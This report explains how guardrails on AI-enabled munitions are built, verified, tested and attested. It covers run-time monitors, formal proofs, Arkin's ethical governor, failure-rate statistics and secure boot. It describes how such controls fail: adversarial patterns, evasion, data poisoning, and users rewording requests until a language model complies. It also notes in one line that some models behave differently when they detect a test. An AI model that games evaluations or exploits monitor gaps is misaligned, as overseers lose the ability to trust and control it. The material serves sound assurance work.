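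Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS worked in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Air Combat Command, which provides the Air Force's combat aircraft, reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried it. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, the cause of 75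 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. That is a developer's estimate, since the laboratory helped develop the system, and the count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the record is good evidence that a monitor can overrule a skilled human for years in front-line aircraft.

This evidence applies only partly to a weapon's guardrails. The ground does not move or try to deceive the aircraft. A pilot also wants to avoid the ground, whereas an operator may strongly want a munition to leave its permitted area. Even Auto GCAS has a pilot override, according to *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored Defense One article that quotes the manufacturer.

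### Calculating the buffer for Limit A

A monitor that waits until the munition reaches the edge of its box acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. A state is everything that matters about the vehicle's motion, such as its position and velocity. The constraint set contains every state that obeys the limit now. The safe set is smaller and contains only states from which the controls can keep the vehicle within the limit from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no brake can stop it in two feet.

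The monitor's rule can then be written exactly:

A check outside the AI model predicts the munition's state if it carries out the model's command, from now until the backup could take effect. If every predicted state in that period is in the safe set, the check passes the command. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

Now suppose that the munition flies straight at the edge of its box at speed v. It covers vτ metres before the backup takes effect. With a braking deceleration of a, it needs another v²/2a metres to stop. Its measured position may also be wrong by up to e metres. The monitor must act when the measured distance to the edge has fallen to

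d = vτ + v²/2a + e

At 40 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 10 m/s² and a position error of 20 metres, d is 20 + 80 + 20 = 120 metres. Other assumptions give quite different distances:

| Movement | Delay (m) | Stop or turn (m) | Position error (m) | Buffer (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 40 m/s, then brakes | 20 | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| Accelerates from 40 m/s at 10 m/s² during the delay, then brakes | 21.25 | 101.25 | 20 | 142.5 |
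| Holds 80 m/s, then brakes | 40 | 320 | 20 | 380 |
| Holds 40 m/s, then turns away | 20 | 160 | 20 | 200 |

Because the rule depends on the proposed command, a munition 130 metres from the edge may hold its speed but not accelerate. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. A winged munition cannot brake to a hover, so it has to turn. With a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², its turning circle has a radius of 160 metres. It needs even more room in a corner of the box, because turning away from one edge can take it towards the other.

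With a 120-metre buffer along each side of a box one kilometre square, the munition can fly at 40 m/s in any direction in 58 percent of the area. At 80 m/s the buffer is wider, and only 6 percent remains. The munition can still enter the buffer slowly or fly parallel to the edge. Limit A allows detonations up to 20 metres outside the box, so designers could drop the position term and shorten the buffer to 100 metres. That would use up the whole tolerance on navigation error and leave no margin for gusts of wind.

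The time limit works the same way. If a dive takes 12 seconds, the monitor has to refuse any dive that would start less than 12 seconds before the authorised period ends.

The backup must also end in a state that stays safe, and hovering is safe only until the battery runs out. Limit A forbids detonating outside the box but not flying there unarmed, so the backup could end by permanently disabling the fuze and landing. Disabling the fuze does not depend on the motors, the wind or the position fix, but it leaves explosive on the ground for someone to clear.

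### What a mathematical proof covers

A monitor of this kind is small enough for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets a specification written in precise logic. Unlike a test, which samples some cases, a proof covers every case that the mathematical description allows. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) distinguishes between two methods. Engineers can deduce the required property from a logical description of the system, or they can use model checking, in which a program examines all possible executions of a model of the system. Some tools check the program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that one of them, Agent Java PathFinder, examines the decision-making code that a robot will run in operation. The check takes place beforehand, so it does not slow the robot down.

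*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers full formal verification of complete, complex systems probably unrealistic, partly because they include learned components. Run-time assurance avoids much of this difficulty because engineers can leave the AI model unverified and concentrate on verifying the monitor, the backup and the switch.

For Limit A, engineers might prove that if the position error never exceeds 20 metres, the delay never exceeds 0.5 seconds and the brakes always deliver at least 10 m/s², then no command from the AI model can take the munition out of its box. The proof cannot establish that these three conditions hold in the physical world. If ice on the propellers reduces braking to 5 m/s², the munition needs 160 metres to stop instead of 80, and in the worst case it crosses the edge by 80 metres, even though the proof is still correct. Hobbs and colleagues warn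 that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its mathematical model. Engineers can allow for more uncertainty in that model, but this requires a wider buffer.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that formal checks of an autonomous system's decisions assume that its sensors are correct. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully, that the processor executes it correctly and that no other program can alter the monitor's memory. Red teams have tested this last assumption by attacking formally verified aircraft software. Tests are therefore still necessary, but they can concentrate on the assumptions behind the proofs, for example by measuring braking with iced propellers.

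The orders loaded into the weapon can also be wrong. If a planner forgets to enter a boundary, a proven monitor will still enforce the incomplete order. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with software that checks before launch whether a robot's mission definition is complete, including its ethical constraints where appropriate. The paper compares this check to a chain of command's review of operations orders. The check can find a missing boundary, but it cannot detect one that is in the wrong place.

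### Arkin's ethical governor

Around 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to extend the outside check from geographic limits to the laws of war. His "ethical governor", funded by the US Army Research Office, sits between a drone's control system and its weapons and can block any attack the control system proposes. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within set bounds.

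The drone's perception software first labels each possible target, for example as a combatant, with a degree of certainty that must exceed a threshold planners set before the mission. The governor describes the scene in statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". It compares these with a list of prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when troops may use force), and a list of obligations, which name targets the drone must attack. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would cause the least harm, and cancels the attack if the expected damage is too great for the target's military importance, rated from one to five. The design requires two people's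 permission to change the rules that encode the laws of war.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and damage thresholds were hypothetical, and the drone identified its targets correctly in both scenarios because Arkin had assumed that accurate identification was achievable. The simulations are evidence that the governor's logic works when its information is correct.

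Later researchers asked whether such logic could be proved correct. Alan Winfield and colleagues had built a similar component, a "consequence engine", for small wheeled robots. It simulates each available action and selects the one whose result is least bad for people. In their experiments, a robot tried to keep other robots, which stood in for humans, from driving into a hole. It succeeded every time when one "human" was in danger, but when two were, it rescued at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

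Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that Agent Java PathFinder could check it. They had to replace the physical arena with a five-by-five grid because the checker needs a finite number of states. They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the person.

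The proof concerned the robot's beliefs. If the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, it would never believe that the human had fallen in. This verifies a property of the decision logic, but a robot whose faulty camera never detects the human also satisfies that property, because it never believes that anyone is in danger. A proof about a weapon's governor would have the same gap wherever the rules refer to what the weapon believes about its target.

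### Objections to the governor

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that someone or something has to classify the people in a scene before the governor can apply any rule. Uniforms alone don't settle the classification, because the law protects unarmed soldiers who could be taken prisoner and allows attacks on civilians while they take part in the fighting. Arkin concedes that even humans find it hard to tell whether a target is legitimate in the fog of war, but expects that robots may eventually do better. That could one day justify using such a robot, but verification would still require testers to measure how well the perception software classifies people, and the governor cannot correct that software's mistakes.

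Another objection, from *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), is that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's prototype produces an answer only by comparing estimated damage with a table that people filled in beforehand. A commander might still find the table useful because it makes the accepted level of harm explicit before the mission and lets lawyers examine it. But nobody can anticipate every situation, and a school bus that turns into the road during an attack may not fit any row.

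*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) raises the opposite complaint, that the governor could block many legitimate attacks and make the weapon useless to an army. It also criticises the governor for not learning and for depending on people to adjust it. That dependence helps verification, because the rules used in battle will be the ones that were tested unless someone changes them.

It is unclear whether any of this has been built into a weapon. When the science writer Hyman asked about the Pentagon's plans for the governor, Arkin replied, "You have to ask them." More recently, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues have worked on testing weapons before they are fielded. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission, including the convoy beside the hospital, and giving it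 readiness scores. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, one means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean improvements on that. The paper describes the method but reports no scores for an actual weapon. Such scores could show how often a governor's decisions go wrong across many scenes, but they would depend on how closely the simulated camera images resemble real ones.

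### Approvals, civilians and false positions

A check outside the AI model works well for limits on place and time because a simple program can compare them with fixed numbers. It also works well for confirming that an approval is present, as in Limit B. The munition's fire-control computer could keep the warhead locked until it receives a digitally signed approval less than 60 seconds old. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter version for some classes of attack. Several designated officers would each have a separately administered legal interlock, and the weapon could use force only if all of them allowed it, so no output of the AI model could substitute for a missing officer's approval.

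The monitor can confirm that an approval exists, but it relies on the tracking software to keep that approval attached to the right truck. For a parked truck, designers can avoid this dependence by tying the approval to coordinates and having the monitor reject any aim point more than, say, 10 metres away. A truck moving at 10 m/s covers 600 metres before a 60-second approval expires, so a fixed point does not work and the monitor has to rely on the tracking software.

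Limit C is even harder to enforce because the monitor would have to recognise civilians, which requires another AI model with its own errors. The argument for run-time assurance depends on the monitor being simpler than the controller it supervises, and here it would be about as complex. A second model could still catch some mistakes, but engineers couldn't prove it correct either. Engineers can enforce cruder rules, such as a ban on attacks within 200 metres of any building on a map. These rules protect many civilians without identifying them, but they also protect enemy soldiers who park beside houses.

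The false satellite signals that can defeat a drone's area limit would also mislead a monitor. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* notes that Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database. A monitor for the munition would probably need similar inputs.

The input manager is the main defence. It can compare the satellite fix with the munition's motion sensors and reject a position that jumps further than the munition could have flown. A false signal that agrees with the munition's apparent motion is harder to detect. Once the input manager rejects the satellite signal, the munition must navigate by its motion sensors alone, and their errors accumulate. If the position error grows by one metre per second, after five minutes it has risen from 20 to 320 metres and the buffer from 120 to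 420 metres. In the one-kilometre box, less than 3 percent of the area remains for unrestricted flight. F3269 permits designers to let the monitor widen the buffer as the error grows, and the monitor can end the flight when no room is left. An enemy with a strong enough jammer could then bring down every munition that obeys the rule, which would give the army that owns them a reason to ask for a way to switch the rule off.

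## How much testing is needed to show that a guardrail holds

Limits A, B and C each set a requirement that testers must show is met "with 95 percent confidence", and that confidence level determines how many trials the army has to run. Limit B allows the munition to dive only at a target its operator has approved, and testing it takes about 30,000 dives without a mistake.

### The rule of three

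Suppose that a guardrail fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no influence on the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, testers rule out every value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out solves the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

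Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the guardrail fails at most once in 1,000 trials. To claim one in a million, they need 3 million trials without a failure. These failure rates are upper limits and don't show how far below them the actual rate is. A guardrail that fails once in 5,000 trials would get through 3,000 trials without a failure more than half the time.

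A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With one failure in 3,000 trials, testers can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630.

| Failures seen | 95% ceiling | Trials to support 1 in 1,000 | Trials to support 1 in 10,000 | Trials to support 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
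| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 105,000 | 10.5 million |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 3,000 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 4,700, they give a bad munition a second chance to pass. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this way about 7.7 percent of the time, although the testers would report 95 percent confidence. If engineers repair the fault instead, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier dives tested a different program.

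The test can also reject good weapons. A munition that breaks Limit B once in 100,000 dives does so at a tenth of the rate the army allows, yet it has about a one in four chance of breaking the limit at least once in 30,000 dives. An army that wants good munitions to pass reliably has to allow a few failures and run more dives.

Test trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose that testers collect 3,000 images of vehicles from 30 flights over the same villages. If the recogniser could get everything right on some flights and everything wrong on others, depending on the light, the images count as no more than 30 independent trials. Even if the recogniser makes no errors in the test, the ceiling on its error rate is then about 1 in 10.

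### Butler and Finelli's argument

At 100 dives a day, 30,000 dives take 300 days and 3 million take 82 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applies similar arithmetic to the failure rates required of flight-control computers. If a system may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years.

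Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how a program improves as engineers find and repair its bugs. One program in the experiment failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

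They concluded that engineers must either accept a requirement modest enough to test or give up establishing the failure rate by experiment. Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, reached a similar view in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, which found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

The argument is decisive for requirements stricter than about one failure in 10 million hours, which Butler and Finelli call the ultrareliable region. Limit B, one failure in 10,000 dives, is much looser. If each dive follows six hours of flight, it equals one failure in 60,000 flight hours, which a large programme of trials can reach. An army could never show by testing that its AI model meets the nuclear criterion of one in a billion.

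Speeding up the trials helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a day, but can be tested in a tenth of a second, needs 1.3 years of testing to reach their target instead of a million. Limit B's fire-control check is somewhat similar because it runs only once per dive. A tester who made the approval knows whether it is valid, so 3 million checks at a tenth of a second each would take three and a half days. But Butler and Finelli warn that judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. For Limit C, somebody has to decide what each scene shows. At one minute per scene, labelling 3 million scenes would take one person about 25 working years.

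### Simulation, prior evidence and separate parts

A computer can simulate 3 million dives, but the ceiling then applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out the smoke of burning vehicles, and smoke causes one wrong dive in 2,000, the munition could complete 3 million simulated dives without a mistake and still have a real error rate 500 times the ceiling. About 6,000 real dives in realistic conditions would probably reveal the problem. Simulation is therefore best for running many variations of cases that testers already understand and for cases too dangerous to fly, while real trials check the simulator.

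Prior evidence can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose engineers have read the code of the approval check and think it is 90 percent likely to have no faults. If it does have a fault, they expect one failure in 10,000 dives. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, about 7,500 clean dives bring the chance of a fault below 5 percent. If they had put the chance of a fault at 50 percent before testing, they would have needed about 29,400 clean dives, almost as many as under the rule of three. Most of the saving comes from the engineers' initial confidence, so an assessor has to ask what justified it. A mathematical proof of the check is a good reason, while 20,000 clean dives by last year's version are a weaker one because the update may have introduced a fault.

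Testing the parts of the system separately, as the nuclear weapons engineers did, reduces the number of trials the most. The munition breaks Limit B only if the AI model proposes an unapproved dive and the fire-control check lets it through. If the model completes 300 trials without a failure and the check completes 3,000, testers can claim failure rates of at most 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, respectively. Multiplying these gives a combined rate of at most 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 trials to show by testing the whole system. Confidence drops to about 90 percent, because either bound could be wrong.

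An error in the munition's tracking software can make both parts fail together. If the software jumps from the approved truck to the car beside it, the model proposes a dive at the car and the check finds a valid approval attached to the car. When one error defeats both parts, the combined failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, meant to fail independently, on a million inputs each. On average a version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing for shared failures takes as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, so a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

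Reliability figures can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards therefore tend not to require it, and an engineer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. Limit B's approval check looks like a case where the army should ask for a reliability figure.

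### Trials that match the conditions of use

The ceiling given by the rule of three applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose they fly 3,000 dives in clear air without a failure and claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. In dust, the tracker loses the approved truck and picks up another in one dive out of 50. If a tenth of the dives in the war take place in dust, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 500, twice the claimed ceiling. If the army moves to a desert where half the dives take place in dust, the rate is at least 1 in 100. If the testers had flown 300 of the 3,000 dives in dust, they would have expected six failures.

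AI models make it harder to choose test conditions, because engineers cannot easily tell which differences matter. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe "brittleness", a rapid loss of performance outside the conditions a model was trained on, sometimes after changes that a person would consider irrelevant. They add that if a developer trains a weapon on images from many climates but tests it only in temperate Europe, adjusting the model to do well in Europe can make it worse in tropical terrain that its training covered. Their examples, such as a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, illustrate how such failures could happen but do not measure how often they do.

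Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested language models on foreign-policy decisions and found that the advice depended on which country the model was advising. Even if a model gave India restrained advice in a thousand scenarios, that would not show it would do the same for the United States. The test covered diplomatic crises, so it is not direct evidence about choosing targets.

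Testers can sample the conditions in the proportions they expect in war, but the resulting overall figure becomes wrong when those proportions change. Alternatively, they can test each condition separately, as Limit C requires. To show that the munition recognises at least 99 percent of protected objects, testers need 299 encounters without a miss for each combination of class and condition. Ten classes and twelve conditions make 120 combinations, which require about 36,000 encounters. A model that recognises 99.5 percent would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through the 299 encounters for any one combination without a miss, so realistic trials would need to be several times larger.

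### Random trials and deliberate attacks

Unlike dust, an enemy looks for the munition's weak spot, and so might an operator who wants to fire when a guardrail blocks the shot.

Suppose an enemy can paint a troop carrier in a million different patterns, and ten of them make the munition mistake it for an ambulance and abort. Testers who try 3,000 patterns at random have about a 97 percent chance of finding none of the ten. They correctly report that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000; the true rate is 1 in 100,000. Now the enemy recovers an unexploded munition, copies its model and tries 50,000 patterns a day on a computer. On average the enemy finds a working pattern within two days and paints it on every troop carrier. The unchanged munition's failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1.

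The rule of three fails here because the enemy's attacks do not come from the same population as the testers' attacks. If 300 test attacks fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of that kind would succeed. That limit does not apply to an attacker who has learned from those failures. Similarly, a language model might refuse 3,000 unlawful sample requests but comply after a determined user rewords one request enough times. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so they may not refuse the same requests in real use.

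Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, can support a different kind of claim, a description of who attacked the munition, for how long, with what equipment and how much knowledge of its design, and what they achieved. If testers still want a number, the natural unit is the team. When ten comparable teams all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance that an eleventh would succeed is about 26 percent. That bound probably doesn't apply to a hostile state's laboratory, which may spend years on the problem.

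The difference matters most for learned guardrails such as Limit C, where anything in the camera's view can affect the model. Limit A depends on only a few quantities, such as position and braking, so an attacker has to falsify one of them. Testers can attack each quantity in turn, and a proof covers every command the AI model could send. Testers still have to find out how far an enemy can push the position error beyond the limit the proof assumes.

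### How the Pentagon tests AI-enabled weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since December 9, 2024, sets the rules for realistic trials of AI. It appears to be the current manual on the subject. In March 2026, Jamison (2026) reported a newer manual in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, but it covers cyber testing during development.

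According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for software and cybersecurity, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. Two recent guidebooks are for developers and testers working at the stage before realistic trials. One is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The other (Department of Defense, 2025) covers autonomous systems and lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies that apply to their testing.

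Under the manual, test organisations work with four sets of data:

- Developers train the model on the training set, which testers may not use to judge its performance in operations.
- Developers tune the model with the validation set, which comes from the same population as the training data.
- Developers and testers share the test set, so that both evaluate the finished model in the same way.
- Testers keep the independent test set to themselves. It must contain no example from the other three, and it must include cases unlike the training data.

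The independent set matters most for a guardrail. If a developer has seen the scenes, a clean result may show only that the model has learned those scenes. Repeated use causes the same problem more slowly, because the developer learns something about the hidden data from each reported failure. The manual allows the set to grow over time but does not require it. New examples would help replace those that have lost their value.

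Testers must also compare their data with the expected battlefield, for example by checking whether the test omits combinations of conditions that occur there. They must examine the complete weapon and its operators as well as the model, and find out whether operators notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. Survivability trials must include attacks on the AI, such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data that developers use, and evasion, which deceives the finished model. After fielding, a monitoring plan has to identify changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

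The Department of Defense does not prescribe a sample size, a maximum failure rate or a minimum effort for the attackers who test a guardrail. Each programme defines what counts as adequate testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff the Pentagon cut in 2025, approves exceptions for programmes on its oversight list. If its test plan allowed it, a team could follow every procedure and still field Limit B after 300 dives without a failure, which support a maximum failure rate of 1 in 100.

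The manual also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most image recognisers do. The Department of Defense intends to add the excluded kinds when test procedures mature. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command has already used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury. The directive on autonomous weapons does not fill the gap, since NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that it contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

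The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with how well it performs in operations, and recommends revising the measures as experience accumulates. KJZZ reports that in the Government Accountability Office survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This is partly reassuring, because a team that has found a risk can test for it.

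The Pentagon now wants more of its evidence to come from use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of October 19, 2026, from the leaders of Project Agincourt, an effort to field autonomous weapons faster. They write that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand. Combat matches the conditions of use better than any test can, but guardrail failures are hard to count there because there is no independent camera at the target, and a strike on the wrong truck may be logged as a success. The letter does not give a start date for operational testing.

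Frequent updates make this harder. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a September 2026 instruction that links operational evaluation to the automated systems programmers use to release new versions. This lets testers catch some faults within hours. But if a new version arrives every month, none will complete 30,000 real dives, so the claim that each version's guardrail holds has to rest largely on simulation and on evidence from earlier versions.

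### Approving a model for one use

A failure rate describes one version of a system doing one task in one set of conditions, so there is a good statistical case for approving each version only for the task and conditions in which it was tested. The former intelligence official writing in The Cipher Brief argues that the Pentagon should accredit models for specific uses and reject any blanket "safe for government" seal. He would let a general model organise the work and leave critical steps to narrower tools accredited for one function. Callahan similarly argues that a system that finds ships at sea needs different test scenarios from one that plans operations in a dense city.

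Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that nobody should assess or regulate "military AI" as a single category. A program that summarises intelligence, a drone that guides itself through the last seconds of an attack and a scheduling tool for spare parts have different weaknesses, so criticism or praise of one may not apply to another. For example, if a language model has summarised 3,000 reports correctly, that is no evidence of how often it would propose an unlawful target.

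One objection to testing each use separately is the number of trials required. If a model has 40 uses and each needs 3,000 trials, the army has to run 120,000 trials and repeat them after a major update. A unit under attack may also need a tool that nobody has approved for its situation. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its offices to field new models quickly, so it has strong reasons to reuse test results.

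ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that under a Pentagon memo of September 28, 2026, the military services may not repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone system in the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When one part of the Pentagon has already cleared a system or accepted a test result, others must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals.

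This keeps each approval tied to a particular use and avoids testing that would add little evidence. Its weak point is the definition of "same". The same enemy drone may appear over a desert base and over a European airport near a wetland, but a recogniser that rarely mistakes birds for drones at the base may often do so at the airport. The airport's commander needs new trials of the recogniser, though probably not of the gun's mechanical safety.

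A narrow approval also has to be enforced. Suppose testers approve the munition for attacks on vehicles in open desert by day, and a commander wants to use it at dusk on the edge of a town. The number in the test report no longer applies, but the munition will still fly. Engineers could load the approved area and hours into the monitor that enforces Limit A, so that the munition will not launch outside them. Otherwise the approval is a procedural guardrail, and the commander who wants to exceed it is also responsible for enforcing it.

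## Checking that the fielded system is the one that was tested

A test report applies to one version of a munition's software, but the munition a soldier launches may hold another. Two years can pass between the trials and the launch, while the manufacturer issues updates, a depot replaces a circuit board, and a unit copies settings from one munition to the next. The army can use cryptography to show, before launch, that a munition still holds the version that passed. Engineers don't need to be able to read the software for this to work, so the method works equally well for navigation programs and AI models.

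### From the test range to the launcher

The chain starts with a hash, a short number that a standard calculation produces from a file. With the common function SHA-256, the number has 256 binary digits, whether the file is a page of text or 14 gigabytes of model weights (the numerical settings that training produces). The same file always gives the same hash. If one digit of the file changes, about half the digits of the hash change, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Testers can hash every file in the munition, list the file names with their hashes, and hash the list to get one number for the whole set. If an inspector later calculates the same number from another munition, the two hold identical files.

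Anyone can calculate a hash, so it does not show who approved the files. The testers therefore add a digital signature, which they calculate from the hash and a private key that they keep secret. A computer in the munition checks the signature using the hash and a public key, which the testers can give to everyone. A passing check proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this set of files. But an old version keeps its valid signature. Suppose version 3 sometimes dived at unapproved trucks and version 4 fixed the fault. Version 3 will still pass the check if someone reinstalls it, unless the munition also stores the highest version number it has accepted in a counter that can only increase, and rejects anything lower.

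Secure boot makes the munition check the signatures on its software whenever it starts. The processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the chip, together with the public key. This program hashes the next program, checks its signature with the key and runs it only if the check succeeds. Each program checks the next in the same way, up to the AI model, and the munition starts only if all the software is signed. An inspector learns little from watching it start, however, because a munition without secure boot would start too.

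Attestation gives the inspector evidence. As each program loads, a security chip adds its hash m to a running record r:

r(new) = H(r(old) followed by m)

H is the hash function. Software can add to the record but cannot take anything out without a restart, so the final value depends on everything that loaded and on the order. The inspector then checks the munition by challenge and response:

1. The inspector's computer sends the munition a random number that it has never used before.
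2. The security chip signs the random number together with the recorded value, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The inspector's computer checks the signature with the public key on file for that munition.
4. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the recorded value with the value for the tested version.

Without the random number, someone could record an untouched munition's answer and replay it at every inspection. A correct answer proves that a chip holding this munition's key recorded the tested files when the munition last started.

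Attestation confirms which version a munition is running, but not how well that version works. If the tested version mistakes one kind of ambulance for a supply truck, every munition in the depot can pass attestation and still make that mistake. The result is also the same whether the version passed 30,000 dives or 300, so an inspector needs the test report as well as the matching number.

### A setting outside the hash

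Suppose the army has chosen the cautious version of Limit C, in which the munition dives only if its model is more than 95 percent confident that the object is not protected. The programmers store this threshold in a settings file so they can adjust it without rebuilding the program. The testers hash the program and the model weights but leave out the settings file.

After the trials, someone changes the 95 to 50. The program and weights are unchanged, so their hash still matches and the signature is still valid. Secure boot starts the munition, and attestation returns the expected value. But the munition will now dive at an object that its model scores as 40 percent likely to be an ambulance. If it aborted in 995 of 1,000 encounters with protected objects during the trials, it might now abort in 930, below the 99 percent that Limit C requires. A technician could easily make this change without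 meaning harm, to fix a munition that kept aborting.

The hashed set therefore has to include everything that can alter the guardrail's decision. For Limit C, that means the weights, the threshold, the program that prepares the camera images, the camera's own software and the arithmetic library. The library is included because a difference in rounding can move a borderline estimate across the threshold. For Limit A, the set includes the assumed braking distance and the margin for position error.

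Some settings, such as the authorised area and time period, have to change before every mission. If the hash of the tested program included these settings, it would not match the one in the test report. Designers can instead put them in a separate mission file, which the commander signs and the security chip reports as a second value. The tested program then accepts only settings within the range that the testers examined. For example, if they examined approvals lasting up to 60 seconds, the mission file could set a limit of 30 seconds but not 90.

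A munition that keeps learning in service stops matching the tested version as soon as its weights change. An army that wants to use attestation therefore has to freeze the model between updates. The munition's hash also does not cover software on a headquarters server that sends it targets, so that software needs a separate check.

### Protecting the chip

Attestation relies on a private key inside a chip that technicians, thieves and enemy engineers may hold in their hands. The main US standard for protecting such keys is FIPS 140-3, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and performs calculations with them. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains that the requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, whose four levels suit settings from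 a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. An unexploded munition in a field is about as unprotected as a module can be. A table by the testing company atsec (2019) sets out what each level requires, including the following:

| Level | Physical protection | Check on the module's own software | Operator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | Any approved integrity check | Separate roles |
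| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Digital signature or keyed code | Login by role or by person |
| 3 | Strong enclosure that reacts when someone opens a cover, and protection against probing | Digital signature | Login by person |
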